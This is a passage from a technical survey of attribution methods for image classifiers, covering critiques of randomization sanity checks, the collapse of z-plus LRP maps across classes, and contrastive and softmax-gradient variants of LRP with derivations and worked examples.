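### Parts of the network that randomization leaves alone

For the next objection, Binder, Weber and colleagues divide the network into a lower part φ, which keeps its trained weights, and an upper part g, which gets random ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever weights g has. A faithful map must therefore give the pixel no relevance before or after randomization, so the two maps will agree there.

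To illustrate this, they randomized VGG-16 above layer 12 and made LRP maps for three photographs, with five sets of random weights. They used the z-rule for the dense layers and the gamma rule, with γ between 1 and 0.01, for the convolutional layers. Many details survived in all five cases, such as the outline of a fish and a man's fingers, while a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant. These uniform areas already had little relevance in maps that explained the summed activations at layer 12 instead of a logit.

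So we should expect similarity scores well above zero, even for a faithful map. But this argument only constrains the pixels to which the lower layers don't respond. In a photograph of a cat and a dog on a lawn, the lawn may have to stay dark, but the argument still allows relevance to move between the two animals.

Skip connections are another reason the heatmaps stay similar. Binder, Weber and colleagues randomized a convolution inside one block of ResNet-34, a residual network, and compared all 1,000 logits before and after. They did this for one convolution in each of the network's four stages. The old and new logits were clearly correlated. When they randomized a convolution in the last block, the LRP map for the correct class barely changed. The relevance that passed through the weights changed strongly, but it was smaller than the relevance that passed through the skip connection.

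They describe this with a simple approximation, in which the output is

A(x; θ) + B(x)

where only A depends on the random weights θ. For any method that explains a sum by adding the explanations of its terms, the part of the map that belongs to B has to stay the same. A method could only get a better score in the test by dropping that part or by adding noise, and either would make the map less faithful.

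This is convincing for a single block, where the output does stay partly the same and the second premise requires little change. It is less convincing for the top-down test, which starts with the last dense layer. No skip connection bypasses that layer, so the first step gives all 1,000 logits new weights. Z-plus also fails on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

### Strongly active features still dominate

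Binder, Weber and colleagues have another argument, which applies to any ReLU network. Even after the upper layers get random weights, the most active features below them will probably still contribute most to the output. Consider a neuron in the first randomized layer. It has L strongly active inputs and S weakly active ones, and every strong activation is at least K times as large as every weak one. Its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Then:

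1. The total contribution of each group is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal with mean zero. Its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared activations.
2. The ratio of the weak total to the strong total has a Cauchy distribution, the distribution of a ratio of two such variables. Its scale is the ratio of their standard deviations, which is at most √(S/L) / K.
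3. If the strong total is positive, the probability that the weak total is at least as large is therefore at most

1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K √(L/S))

For groups of equal size and a tenfold gap, this is 1/2 − arctan(10)/π, or about 3%. The bound gets weaker when the gap is small or when the weak inputs greatly outnumber the strong ones:

| Gap K | Weak inputs per strong input | Probability is at most |
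|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 25% |

To see which values occur in practice, Binder, Weber and colleagues measured the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the top 5, 10 or 15% of activations in each layer with the bottom 10 to 50%, and found that the probabilities were generally low. The probabilities were almost zero in some layers of ResNet-50, because the weaker half of the activations was close to zero.

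With both gradient times input and the alpha-beta rule, if two inputs feed only the same neuron and both contribute positively, the one with the larger contribution receives at least as much relevance in absolute value. Regions with strong activations should therefore stand out in the heatmap before and after randomization. The theorem behind this covers only a single neuron, and the evidence that whole networks behave the same way comes from looking at example maps.

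Under z-plus the effect is stronger than the theorem implies. Random weights are positive for about half of the inputs in each group, and those inputs share the relevance in proportion to activation times weight. If two groups of equal size have many inputs, and activations are ten times larger in one group, that group gets about 10/11 (91%) of the relevance for almost any draw of the weights. The relevance that enters the intact layers then looks much like a map of their activations.

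The theorem helps explain why the z-plus map survives randomization, but it doesn't show that the original map was correct. It compares active inputs with nearly inactive ones, and in a picture of a cat and a dog, the features of both animals are strongly active. The trained cat logit can have positive weights for the cat's features and negative weights for the dog's, whereas a logit with random weights wouldn't systematically favor the cat. The theorem doesn't rule out this difference, and a faithful map should show it.

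### Occlusion tests favour the methods that fail

A conflict between two kinds of test originally motivated these objections. Binder, Weber and colleagues compared the randomization scores with an occlusion test, which hides the most relevant parts of an image first and measures how fast the softmax score falls. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and the same three networks as for the activations. For each map, they took the 30 square regions with the highest average relevance, using regions 8 and 15 pixels wide in separate runs, and replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the result looks less unnatural than an image with random patches.

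Guided backprop and several versions of LRP were substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding the pixels that matter for the trained network's score. Guided backprop and LRP had done worse than these three methods in the randomization test, so someone who relied on that test to choose a method would get maps that are worse at finding those pixels.

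Binder, Weber and colleagues consider the occlusion test more relevant because it examines the trained network that people will use, rather than a randomized one that nobody would deploy. They acknowledge that occlusion produces partly unnatural images and that the results can depend on how a region is hidden.

Guided backprop's success complicates the argument it is meant to support. According to Nie and colleagues, guided backprop approximately reconstructs the image whichever logit it starts from. If it still beats the gradient at occlusion, then a map can score well by marking the conspicuous parts of the picture. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so hiding the conspicuous parts usually hides the evidence for the predicted class as well. The occlusion results show that these maps find important pixels, but not that they find different pixels for different classes.

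Binder, Weber and colleagues also concede part of the case against LRP, accepting that changing the weights should change the prediction and therefore the map. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. In the version published in 2023, they write that the similarity score "should only be used as a binary test" for whether randomization has any effect on the explanation. They also soften their conclusion from arguing against ranking methods by randomization to warning against relying on any single test.

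They suggest two ways to improve the test: leaving out pixels the model does not respond to, and leaving out relevance that passes through skip connections. Both would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be the same for every network.

### Bounds that do not depend on the size of the weights

A later defence is more mathematical. In the 2025 paper on value bounds, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan note that their limits on alpha-beta relevance, such as the range from 0 to 1 under z-plus, don't contain the size of the network's weights. They also bound the factor by which one transition matrix can lengthen a vector:

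√R × √((1 + β)² + β²)

where R is the number of neurons in the upper layer. The corresponding bound for the gradient is a product of the layers' weight norms, which can be very large. They interpret the difference as robustness, compare it to clipping large gradients, and say that it explains why LRP reacts so little to top-down randomization.

The claim about robustness has some experimental support. Researchers made 25, 50 or 100 altered copies of an image, either by adding noise or by changing the colours, and averaged the maps. They repeated this with a second set of copies and measured the distance between the two averages. After they rescaled the averages to equal length, the median distance for the gradient was 2.1 to 5.1 times as large as for z-plus, depending on the network and the kind of alteration. For α = 2 and β = 1 the advantage was smaller, and in one case the gradient did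 slightly better. These results are a reason to prefer z-plus when the map needs to stay stable under changes in lighting.

The map stays the same when the weights change because propagation contracts the differences between relevance vectors. A limit on the size of the scores doesn't measure this contraction or explain the result. Suppose a neuron has two equally active inputs with weights 9 and 1, so z-plus gives them shares of 0.9 and 0.1. If randomization swaps the weights, the shares become 0.1 and 0.9. The size of the weights is the same and every score is still between 0 and 1, yet most of the relevance has moved. Like z-plus, the z-rule gives the same shares when all of a neuron's weights and its bias are multiplied by ten, but its maps still change when the upper layers get random weights.

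Robustness to changes in the image is also different from insensitivity to changes in the network. Adding a little noise to a photograph should not change the explanation, because the prediction stays the same. Replacing the last layer changes the computation being explained, so the explanation should change too.

### Revised randomization tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the test's results depend on the images. If a photograph contains only one object, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. To repair the test, Yona and Greenfeld built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and guided backprop both passed. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the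 label and differed visibly from the maps of a random network.

This is evidence that guided backprop depends on training, but not that it depends on the upper layers, because the two networks also had different lower layers. A network whose task depends only on the digit can learn to suppress the shape in its lower layers, and a collapsed map would show that suppression.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test and compares ten methods, including z-plus. The smooth version deals with noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image, for both the trained and the randomized network, and then comparing the two averages. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this made the gradient-based methods look considerably less sensitive to randomization, as expected from the noise objection. It barely changed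 the results for z-plus and guided backprop.

Without averaging, the largest SSIM gap between any two methods was about 0.38 on VGG-16 and 0.50 on ResNet-18. Averaging reduced these to about 0.34 and 0.46, so the noise it removes accounts for only about a tenth of the largest gap. Using more copies changed the results little, but averaging may not remove every kind of noise that the objection covers.

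The efficient version drops the similarity score. It sorts the relevance values of a map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network gets random weights:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The revised test is based on the idea that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so its map should be less orderly. The rankings differed considerably from those in the original test. Guided backprop moved above the gradient, and no method was best on all the networks and datasets. Random attributions scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings a few real methods scored slightly lower than the random attributions.

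The efficient version can miss class sensitivity because a histogram records how many pixels have each value, but not where they are. If the relevance moved from a cat to a dog of the same size, the entropy could stay exactly the same, and the score would then be zero.

The order of randomization also matters. Hedström and colleagues mostly randomize from the bottom up, and Binder, Weber and colleagues also suggest this because it removes the strongly active features that otherwise persist. But new weights in the bottom layer change the activations in every layer above it, and therefore every transition matrix. They also directly change the lower matrices, which determine the common map towards which the z-plus maps collapse. A method can therefore respond strongly to bottom-up randomization and still be insensitive to the last layer, so a test for rank collapse should randomize from the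 top down.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new versions generally scored higher than the original, but for the group of methods that included z-plus on VGG-16, all three versions scored about the same (0.651, 0.649 and 0.650).

They conclude that all ten methods, including z-plus and guided backprop, pass the yes-or-no check, because every map changed to some degree. But the check sets no minimum size for the change and randomizes the weights in every layer, so almost any method that uses the network would pass. The results of Sixt and colleagues concern the more specific question of whether the map changes when only the upper layers do.

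### Which objections also apply to a class swap

The evidence from Sixt and colleagues includes near-identical maps for different classes of one trained network. That comparison uses no random weights and the same activations for both classes, so several objections to the randomization test don't apply to it. Skip connections can't explain the similarity by preserving the old output, because the network hasn't changed. The Cauchy formula describes random weights, but the cat and dog logits both have trained ones. The complaint that randomization produces a network nobody would use doesn't apply either.

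The noise objection does apply here, because noise affects SSIM the same way whatever the reason for comparing two maps. Part of the difference between the gradient maps for two classes may be noise, so their lower SSIM doesn't prove that they show the right evidence for each class. But the objection again affects only the methods that pass, and it can't explain why the z-plus maps for two classes agree almost perfectly.

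If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lawn, the patch is irrelevant to every class, and all the class maps should be dark there. This limits how much two faithful maps can differ. But the limit is the same for every method on the same network, and the unaffected methods gave maps for different logits with an SSIM of only 0.4 to 0.8.

Strong activations do attract relevance, which helps explain the failure. Under z-plus, when a picture contains a cat and a dog, the features of both receive relevance whichever animal's logit the pass starts from. The identical maps can be faithful to both logits only if the network uses the same pixels for both animals. This is unlikely for objects in separate places, because Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that hiding an object usually lowers its logit more than hiding the rest of the picture does.

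## Subtracting a map for the other classes

If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same almost everywhere, subtracting one from the other should remove what they share and leave the differences. Zhang and colleagues proposed this in 2016 for Excitation Backprop, their version of the z-plus rule, and Gu and colleagues adapted it to LRP in 2018. The resulting contrastive maps identify the right object more often than plain z-plus maps, even though most of the transition matrices stay the same and still collapse.

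### Two ways to define the opposite of a class

Zhang and colleagues subtract a map for "not cat". They add an imaginary output whose weights are the negatives of the cat logit's weights, so a neuron that counts against "cat" counts in favour of "not cat". The z-plus pass from this output differs from the ordinary one only in the top layer. They can therefore subtract there and send the difference down in a single pass:

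r_1 = Z_1 Z_2 ... Z_{n−1} (Z_n − N_n) q

Here N_n is the z-plus transition matrix for the negated weights. At the end they replace negative scores with zero.

Suppose the top hidden layer has four equally active neurons and the cat logit's weights are 3, 1, −1 and −1. The cat column of Z_n is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) and the cat column of N_n is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), so the pass continues with their difference, (0.75, 0.25, −0.5, −0.5). The alpha-beta rule would give the same column in the top layer with α = β = 1. These values break the rule's condition that α − β = 1, so the column sums to zero instead of one.

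The formula for contrastive LRP is

max(0, R − R_dual)

where R is the map for the class and R_dual is the map for its opposite. Gu and colleagues use z-plus in every layer except the first, and they define the opposite in two ways. One version negates the weights, as in contrastive Excitation Backprop. The other treats all the remaining classes together as the opposite. It takes the logit S of the explained class and spreads the same amount evenly over the others. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, write this as a single start vector. With C classes, it has S at the explained class and −S/(C − 1) at every other class, so it sums to zero.

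The two maps must have the same total, or the subtraction will leave some of the shared map behind. Gu and colleagues start both passes from the same score and rely on conservation to keep the totals equal, so they don't normalize the maps afterwards. They also leave out the biases, which could absorb different amounts of relevance in the two passes. In Sixt and colleagues' description of the method, the second pass starts from the other classes' own logits, and each map is divided by its sum before the subtraction. The difference still sums to zero, but this version weights the other classes unequally.

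Because the scores sum to zero, the positive and negative parts of the map have the same total magnitude. Clipping the negative scores therefore removes half of the difference, including every pixel that favours the other classes.

### The part that has not collapsed

Let d be the difference vector and M the product of the transition matrices below it. If M has rank one and its columns sum to one, every column is the same vector u, and

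M d = u (d_1 + d_2 + ...) = 0

An exact collapse would therefore produce a blank contrastive map. In a real network the columns of M differ slightly. We can write M as a matrix whose columns all equal the average column, plus a matrix E of deviations from it. The first matrix sends d to zero, so

M d = E d

Everything visible in a contrastive map comes from E, the part of the product that has not yet collapsed.

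In the earlier 2×2 example, each layer multiplies the difference between "cat" and "dog" by 0.3. After five layers, the contrastive map is (0.00243, −0.00243), while the cat map is about (0.572, 0.428). Clipping the contrastive map's negative value to 0 and rescaling its peak to 1 gives (1, 0), which correctly marks the first neuron as the one that favours "cat".

Rescaling hides how small the remainder was. The rescaled map is (1, 0) both after one layer, when 30% of the relevance differs between the classes, and after five layers, when 0.24% does. A small remainder can mean that the two classes use nearly the same evidence or that the difference has passed through many layers, but the rescaled map shows neither.

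The size of the remainder also depends on which map is subtracted. If the map is for the same class with its weights negated, the difference is as large as possible when it leaves the top layer, because a weight can't be both positive and negative and so the two columns never overlap. If the map is for the other classes, the top layer already shrinks the difference, because different logits share some of their positive inputs.

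### When rescaling reveals only rounding error

Rescaling enlarges the remainder and any numerical error by the same factor. Single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so errors of this size are hard to avoid. In the 2×2 example they compare with the remainder as follows:

| Layers | Remainder | Error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ relative to the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00243 | 0.0025% |
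| 10 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| 14 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 125% |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 1,700 times as large |

After ten layers rescaling still reveals a signal, but from about the fourteenth layer it mostly reveals error.

Rounding can make a column sum to slightly more than one, so the difference vector no longer sums to zero. The layers below preserve this surplus while shrinking the rest of the vector, and they distribute it in the same proportions as u. With a surplus of 6 × 10⁻⁸ after 20 layers, the rescaled map is about (1, 0.75), which is the shared map again. With a deficit of the same size, clipping leaves a blank map. A collapsed contrastive map could therefore show the objects in the photograph clearly but contain no information about the class. Repeating the pass in double precision would reveal this error, because a real signal would stay the same.

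Unequal losses to biases have the same effect, but larger. If the cat pass lost 15% of its relevance to biases and the opposite pass lost 16%, the difference would contain a copy of the shared map at 1% of its strength, which is four times the five-layer remainder.

On VGG-16 the remainder seems to be well above rounding error. Sixt and colleagues say that contrastive LRP gives results similar to their difference image for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", which has an L1 norm of 0.000371. The image's colour scale extends to −0.005, which suggests that the norm is an average over pixels, because if it were a sum, a single pixel with a difference of that size would exceed it. An average of 0.000371 is about 6,000 times the spacing of single-precision numbers just below 1, which leaves a wide margin even if rounding errors build up over the layers.

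### How often contrastive maps find the right object

Zhang and colleagues tested their method with what they call the pointing game. Each method receives an image and the name of an object category in it, and scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies within 15 pixels of an object of that category. They used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 40,137 from COCO, which has 80 categories and many pictures with several kinds of object. They retrained only the output layer of each network.

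The table gives the percentage of hits on a difficult subset, where the named objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet.

| Network | VOC: z-plus | VOC: contrastive | VOC: gradient | COCO: z-plus | COCO: contrastive | COCO: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S | 52.9 | 61.7 | 59.8 | 27.7 | 37.0 | 30.1 |
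| VGG-16 | 55.1 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 32.5 | 44.2 | 30.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4 | 72.3 | 61.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 | 36.3 |

Always pointing at the centre of the image would score 42.6% on VOC and 19.4% on COCO. Subtraction adds 9 to 12 points in all six cases and puts the method ahead of the gradient in each of them. Plain z-plus beats the gradient in only two.

These maps stop at an intermediate layer, so the relevance doesn't pass through the whole network, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gain. On GoogLeNet, accuracy varied little between the first and third pooling layers, although the first is close to the pixels.

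The same researchers tried the subtraction with other methods, using GoogLeNet and the difficult VOC subset. It raised the deconvnet's score from 49.4% to 67.7% but made no difference to class activation mapping (CAM), which sums the last convolutional layer's activations with signed weights. These results fit the shared-map explanation, because the deconvnet discards negative values and so has a large shared part to remove, whereas changing the sign of the weights only reverses the sign of a CAM map.

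They also tested removing normalization, the step that divides each neuron's shares by their sum. The accuracy of the contrastive maps fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly below the score for pointing at the centre. Without normalization, the columns have different sums, so a nearly rank-one product no longer maps the difference to zero, and the shared map can reappear in the result. Giving the two unnormalized maps equal totals before the subtraction raised the accuracy to 58.1%.

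Subtraction makes maps worse for finding the full extent of an object. On about 50,000 ImageNet images, Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the brightest part of each GoogLeNet map and counted an error if it overlapped too little with the correct box. The error rate was 38.7% for plain z-plus and 57.0% for the contrastive version. The contrastive version tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. In another test, they matched phrases from captions to regions of photographs. With subtraction, the top-ranked region was correct less often overall (26.2% against 28.5%) but more often for small regions (21.2% against 15.0%).

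Gu and colleagues ran a different pointing game on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They kept the brightest pixels, up to a chosen share of the map's total relevance, and checked whether these lay inside the object's bounding box. Both versions of contrastive LRP beat plain LRP at every share tested, on both AlexNet and VGG-16. Most of these images have one main object, so the result mainly shows that subtraction removes relevance from the background.

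They also replaced the 9 × 9 pixels around each map's peak with average values and measured how far the network's output for the correct class fell:

| Network | Plain LRP | Contrastive, other classes | Contrastive, negated weights | Guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.184 |
| VGG-16 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 | 0.448 |

The gain is small on VGG-16, where guided backprop does best even though its maps hardly depend on the class. Like the other occlusion tests on single-object pictures, this one provides little evidence about class discrimination.

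The second most probable class is a better target, because its evidence often lies in a less conspicuous object. Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG-16 with this class, using patches from 1 to 9 pixels wide. Covering the peak of the plain LRP map made the second class more probable, presumably because the peak lay on the main object. Random patches also made it more probable, but patches placed using contrastive LRP did not. Contrastive LRP also outperformed Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backprop with Grad-CAM, at every patch size. These results are good evidence that the remainder contains information about the class.

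Gu and colleagues report a similar result for hidden neurons. They gave VGG-16 a photograph of a toyshop and picked eight active neurons in its first dense layer. Plain LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight, while the version with negated weights highlighted a lion for one, a gorilla for another and a panda for a third. They then covered the part of the image at each map's peak and recorded how all eight activations changed. The neuron the map was meant to explain often had the largest drop.

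### The collapse underneath

Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive Excitation Backprop increases class sensitivity, but object that it does not solve the convergence problem. They argue that with more dense layers, the maps would again become globally insensitive to the class. They also say that contrastive LRP does not solve the problem.

The objection is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the measured gains. The pointing game uses only the position of the peak, so a peak of 0.001 counts as much as a peak of 0.5. The objection is about how much of the map remains after the subtraction, which the pointing game doesn't measure.

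By the earlier averaging estimate, a dense layer with random weights and 4,096 inputs shrinks a difference to about 1/44 of its size. Three more such layers would reduce the VGG-16 remainder from 0.000371 to roughly 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is below single-precision spacing. Trained layers probably shrink differences less.

More layers can also make a contrastive map misleading long before rounding matters, because the remainder itself collapses. Suppose that every layer has three neurons and the columns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). One contrast starts as (1, −1, 0), favouring the first neuron, and another starts as (0, 1, −1), favouring the second:

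| Layers | First contrast | Second contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) |
| 1 | (0.3, −0.1, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.1, −0.3) |
| 5 | (0.01563, −0.00001, −0.01562) | (0.01562, 0.00001, −0.01563) |

After five layers both maps highlight the first neuron, and rescaling makes them look identical. Each layer shrinks some differences to half their size and others to a tenth, so only the slowest-shrinking differences remain. Subtracting the shared map exposes a second shared pattern, which can differ between classes only in strength and sign, even at higher numerical precision.

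In a convolutional network, the differences that shrink slowest are probably differences in location, since the collapse within each location is faster. If the relevance at location p is m_p u_p for one class and m'_p u_p for its opposite, subtraction leaves

(m_p − m'_p) u_p

Such a map can highlight the zebra and leave out the elephant, which is what the pointing game rewards. But the pattern u_p is the same for every class, so the map can't show which details of the zebra mattered. This would also explain why, as Gu and colleagues concede, their maps for similar classes remain similar. Two dog breeds differ in details at the same place in the image, and the collapse has removed those details.

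Most image classifiers have few dense layers, so the objection matters more for other architectures. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) extends the contrastive method to recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at each time step. Over a long sequence, the unrolled network becomes a long product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues expect positive-only rules to collapse there too, but leave the question of how quickly to further work.

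### Later contrastive methods

Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019), in *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, applied subtraction to SSD, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them. With z-plus, the "dog" and "cat" maps for a detected dog were almost the same. Their method takes one z-plus step down from the chosen class, subtracts the average relevance that the other classes would send, and continues with z-plus. Since the pass is linear, this is contrastive LRP with the other classes as the opposite, except that the method keeps the negative scores and shows them in a second colour. In one example, they compared the "dog" and "sheep" maps to look for the reason the detector had mistaken a dog for a sheep.

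SSD also predicts how far to shift and stretch each box. These outputs are not classes and can be negative, so Tsunakawa and colleagues follow the contributions with the same sign as the output. They then subtract an overall average.

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives an argument for contrast that doesn't depend on collapse. In a linear classifier, raising every class's weight for one feature by the same amount raises all the logits equally. The softmax probabilities stay the same, but the feature's score changes in every single-class explanation. Subtracting an average of the other classes' scores removes this arbitrary shift.

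Contrastive z-plus maps don't have this property. Suppose that two features are equally active, and that their weights are 2 and −1 for "cat" and −1 and 2 for "dog". The contrast for "cat" is (1, −1), whether the opposite is defined as "dog" or as "cat" with negated weights. Adding 2 to both classes' weights for the second feature leaves the probabilities unchanged. With "dog" as the opposite, the contrast becomes (0.67, −0.67). With negated weights, it becomes (0.67, 0.33), because "cat" no longer has any negative weights and so there is nothing to subtract. The second feature then counts in favour of "cat", although its weight for "dog" is still larger.

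Wang and Wang compare three kinds of contrast. Mean contrast subtracts the average of the other classes' maps, max contrast subtracts only the map of the strongest other class, and weighted contrast subtracts an average that gives more weight to the more probable classes. For gradient methods, weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit. Their experiments use gradients, Grad-CAM and activations multiplied by gradients, but not z-plus.

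Mean contrast gave almost the same Grad-CAM maps as no contrast on photographs of birds from 200 species, because the positive and negative scores of the other 199 classes largely cancelled in the average. This result does not apply to z-plus, where the other classes' maps are non-negative and nearly identical. Their average is the shared map, so subtracting it has a large effect.

In their main test, Wang and Wang used bird photographs for which VGG-16 gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. They kept the pixels with positive scores for that species and blurred the rest. The species' average probability, counting only the top two species, rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.78 with weighted contrast. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test and got 0.46 and 0.76. They point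 out that the advantage is unsurprising because the contrastive version explains the same probability that the test measures. When they used photographs whose second species had a probability below 0.1, contrast no longer helped when keeping pixels with positive scores. The probability of the top species was 0.981 without contrast and 0.979 with it.

Contrastive maps can also compare images instead of classes. *DiffCAM* (Li, 2025) shows how an image differs from a reference group, which may belong to the same class.

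*CASE* modifies Grad-CAM by removing from the explained class's gradient the component along the average gradient of the classes most often confused with it. If the two gradients were parallel, nothing would be left and the map would be blank. In all 4,774 maps the paper checked, the remainder was at least 10⁻⁴ times as long as the original gradient. Grad-CAM uses ordinary gradients, which don't collapse in the way z-plus does, so this result doesn't rule out blank contrastive z-plus maps. In the 2×2 example, the same ratio would fall below 10⁻⁴ after nine layers.

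## Starting the backward pass from the softmax gradient

Contrastive LRP gives equal weight to the maps of all the other classes when it subtracts them. When it explains "zebra" in a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, "elephant" gets the same weight as "teapot". In 2019, Iwana and colleagues proposed softmax-gradient LRP, which gives more weight to the other classes to which the network assigns higher probability. It changes only the start vector and keeps the rest of contrastive LRP, including the z-plus rule in the hidden layers.

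### Deriving the start vector

Let y_n be the logit of class n. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_n = exp(y_n) / T, where T = Σ_k exp(y_k)

The start vector for a target class t consists of the derivatives of p_t with respect to each logit. For the target's own logit, the quotient rule gives

∂p_t/∂y_t = (exp(y_t) T − exp(y_t)²) / T² = p_t (1 − p_t)

The logit of any other class n appears only in the denominator, so

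∂p_t/∂y_n = −exp(y_t) exp(y_n) / T² = −p_t p_n

The other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_t, so their start values add up to −p_t (1 − p_t) and the whole vector sums to zero. The sum must be zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. As with contrastive LRP, the zero sum means that only the part of the matrix product that has not collapsed reaches the map.

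The backward pass is linear, so we can write the map, before clipping, as

p_t (1 − p_t) × (h_t − Σ α_n h_n), with α_n = p_n / (1 − p_t)

where the sum runs over the rivals and h_n is the z-plus map from a start value of 1 at class n. The weights α_n sum to one. They are the probabilities the network would give the rivals if the target were ruled out. This is the weighted contrast of Wang and Wang, applied to z-plus maps. Contrastive LRP has the same form with every α_n equal to 1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. With only two classes, the two methods give the same map after rescaling.

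Wang and Wang nevertheless call the use of the softmax gradient as a starting relevance "insufficiently justified". They don't elaborate, but the justification does have a gap. Backpropagating a plain gradient from these values gives exactly the gradient of the probability, by the chain rule. Relevance rules divide by each neuron's total input, which breaks this equivalence. Even the z-rule gives the probability's gradient times the input only if it starts from y_n × ∂p_t/∂y_n. Those values don't generally sum to zero, so under z-plus the result would still contain a copy of the shared map. The softmax gradient is therefore best seen as a way to choose the weights of a subtraction, and the resulting map does not explain the probability as a gradient does.

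### Which rival dominates the subtraction

Suppose a network with three classes gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and we explain the first. The last column of the table shows contrastive LRP's start values, rescaled to the same total:

| Class | Probability | Softmax gradient | Equal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| First rival | 0.2 | −0.14 | −0.105 |
| Second rival | 0.1 | −0.07 | −0.105 |

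The first rival accounts for two thirds of the subtraction under the softmax gradient and half under equal penalties.

With 1,000 classes the difference is much larger. Suppose "zebra" has a probability of 0.7, "elephant" has 0.2, and the other 998 classes share the remaining 0.1. "Elephant" still accounts for two thirds of the subtraction under the softmax gradient, but only 0.1% under equal penalties, where the subtracted map is essentially an average over classes that are not in the picture.

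This average may be a poor guide to what "zebra" and "elephant" have in common. Suppose the three maps distribute their relevance over the picture as follows, with the differences exaggerated to make them easier to see:

| Map | On the zebra | On the elephant | On the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zebra" | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| "Elephant" | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average of the other classes | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
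| "Zebra" minus equally weighted rivals | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| "Zebra" minus softmax-weighted rivals | 0.033 | −0.020 | −0.013 |

Equal penalties remove the lawn but leave both animals equally bright. The softmax weights remove the elephant too.

### How equal penalties can misplace relevance

Iwana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that has three output classes. The second input activates a hidden neuron that is strongly connected to the target class. The two rival classes also send negative relevance to this neuron, and their equal penalties together cancel all the relevance it received from the target. The remaining relevance reaches the third input instead of the second. Iwana and colleagues attribute this error to the equal weighting of the rivals.

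A version with numbers shows how this can happen. Three hidden neurons A, B and C each have an activation of 1:

| Class | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.730 |
| Close rival | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.268 |
| Remote rival | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.002 |

A contributes most to the target's logit. A and B separate the target from the close rival equally well, since each contributes 2 more to the target than to that rival. Under z-plus, the target's shares are (0.6, 0.4, 0), the close rival's are (0.25, 0, 0.75) and the remote rival's are (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the two rivals with equal weights leaves (−0.025, 0.4, −0.375), so only B has positive relevance. Subtracting them with softmax weights, about 0.993 for the close rival and 0.007 for the remote one, leaves (0.345, 0.4, −0.745), so A and B are again nearly equal.

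The fault in this example comes partly from z-plus. The remote rival has a low logit because of negative contributions from B and C, but z-plus ignores these and assigns all the rival's relevance to A. Under equal penalties, a class with almost no probability can therefore reduce A's relevance as much as a close rival could. The softmax weights make this error harmless by giving such classes almost no influence.

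### Near-certain predictions and improbable classes

As the target's probability approaches 1, the start values approach zero. If the target's probability is 0.9999 and two rivals split the rest 2 to 1, the start values are about 0.0001, −0.000067 and −0.000033. These are in the same proportions as 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07, so the map is the same after rescaling. Iwana and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute value before displaying it, which hides the shrinkage.

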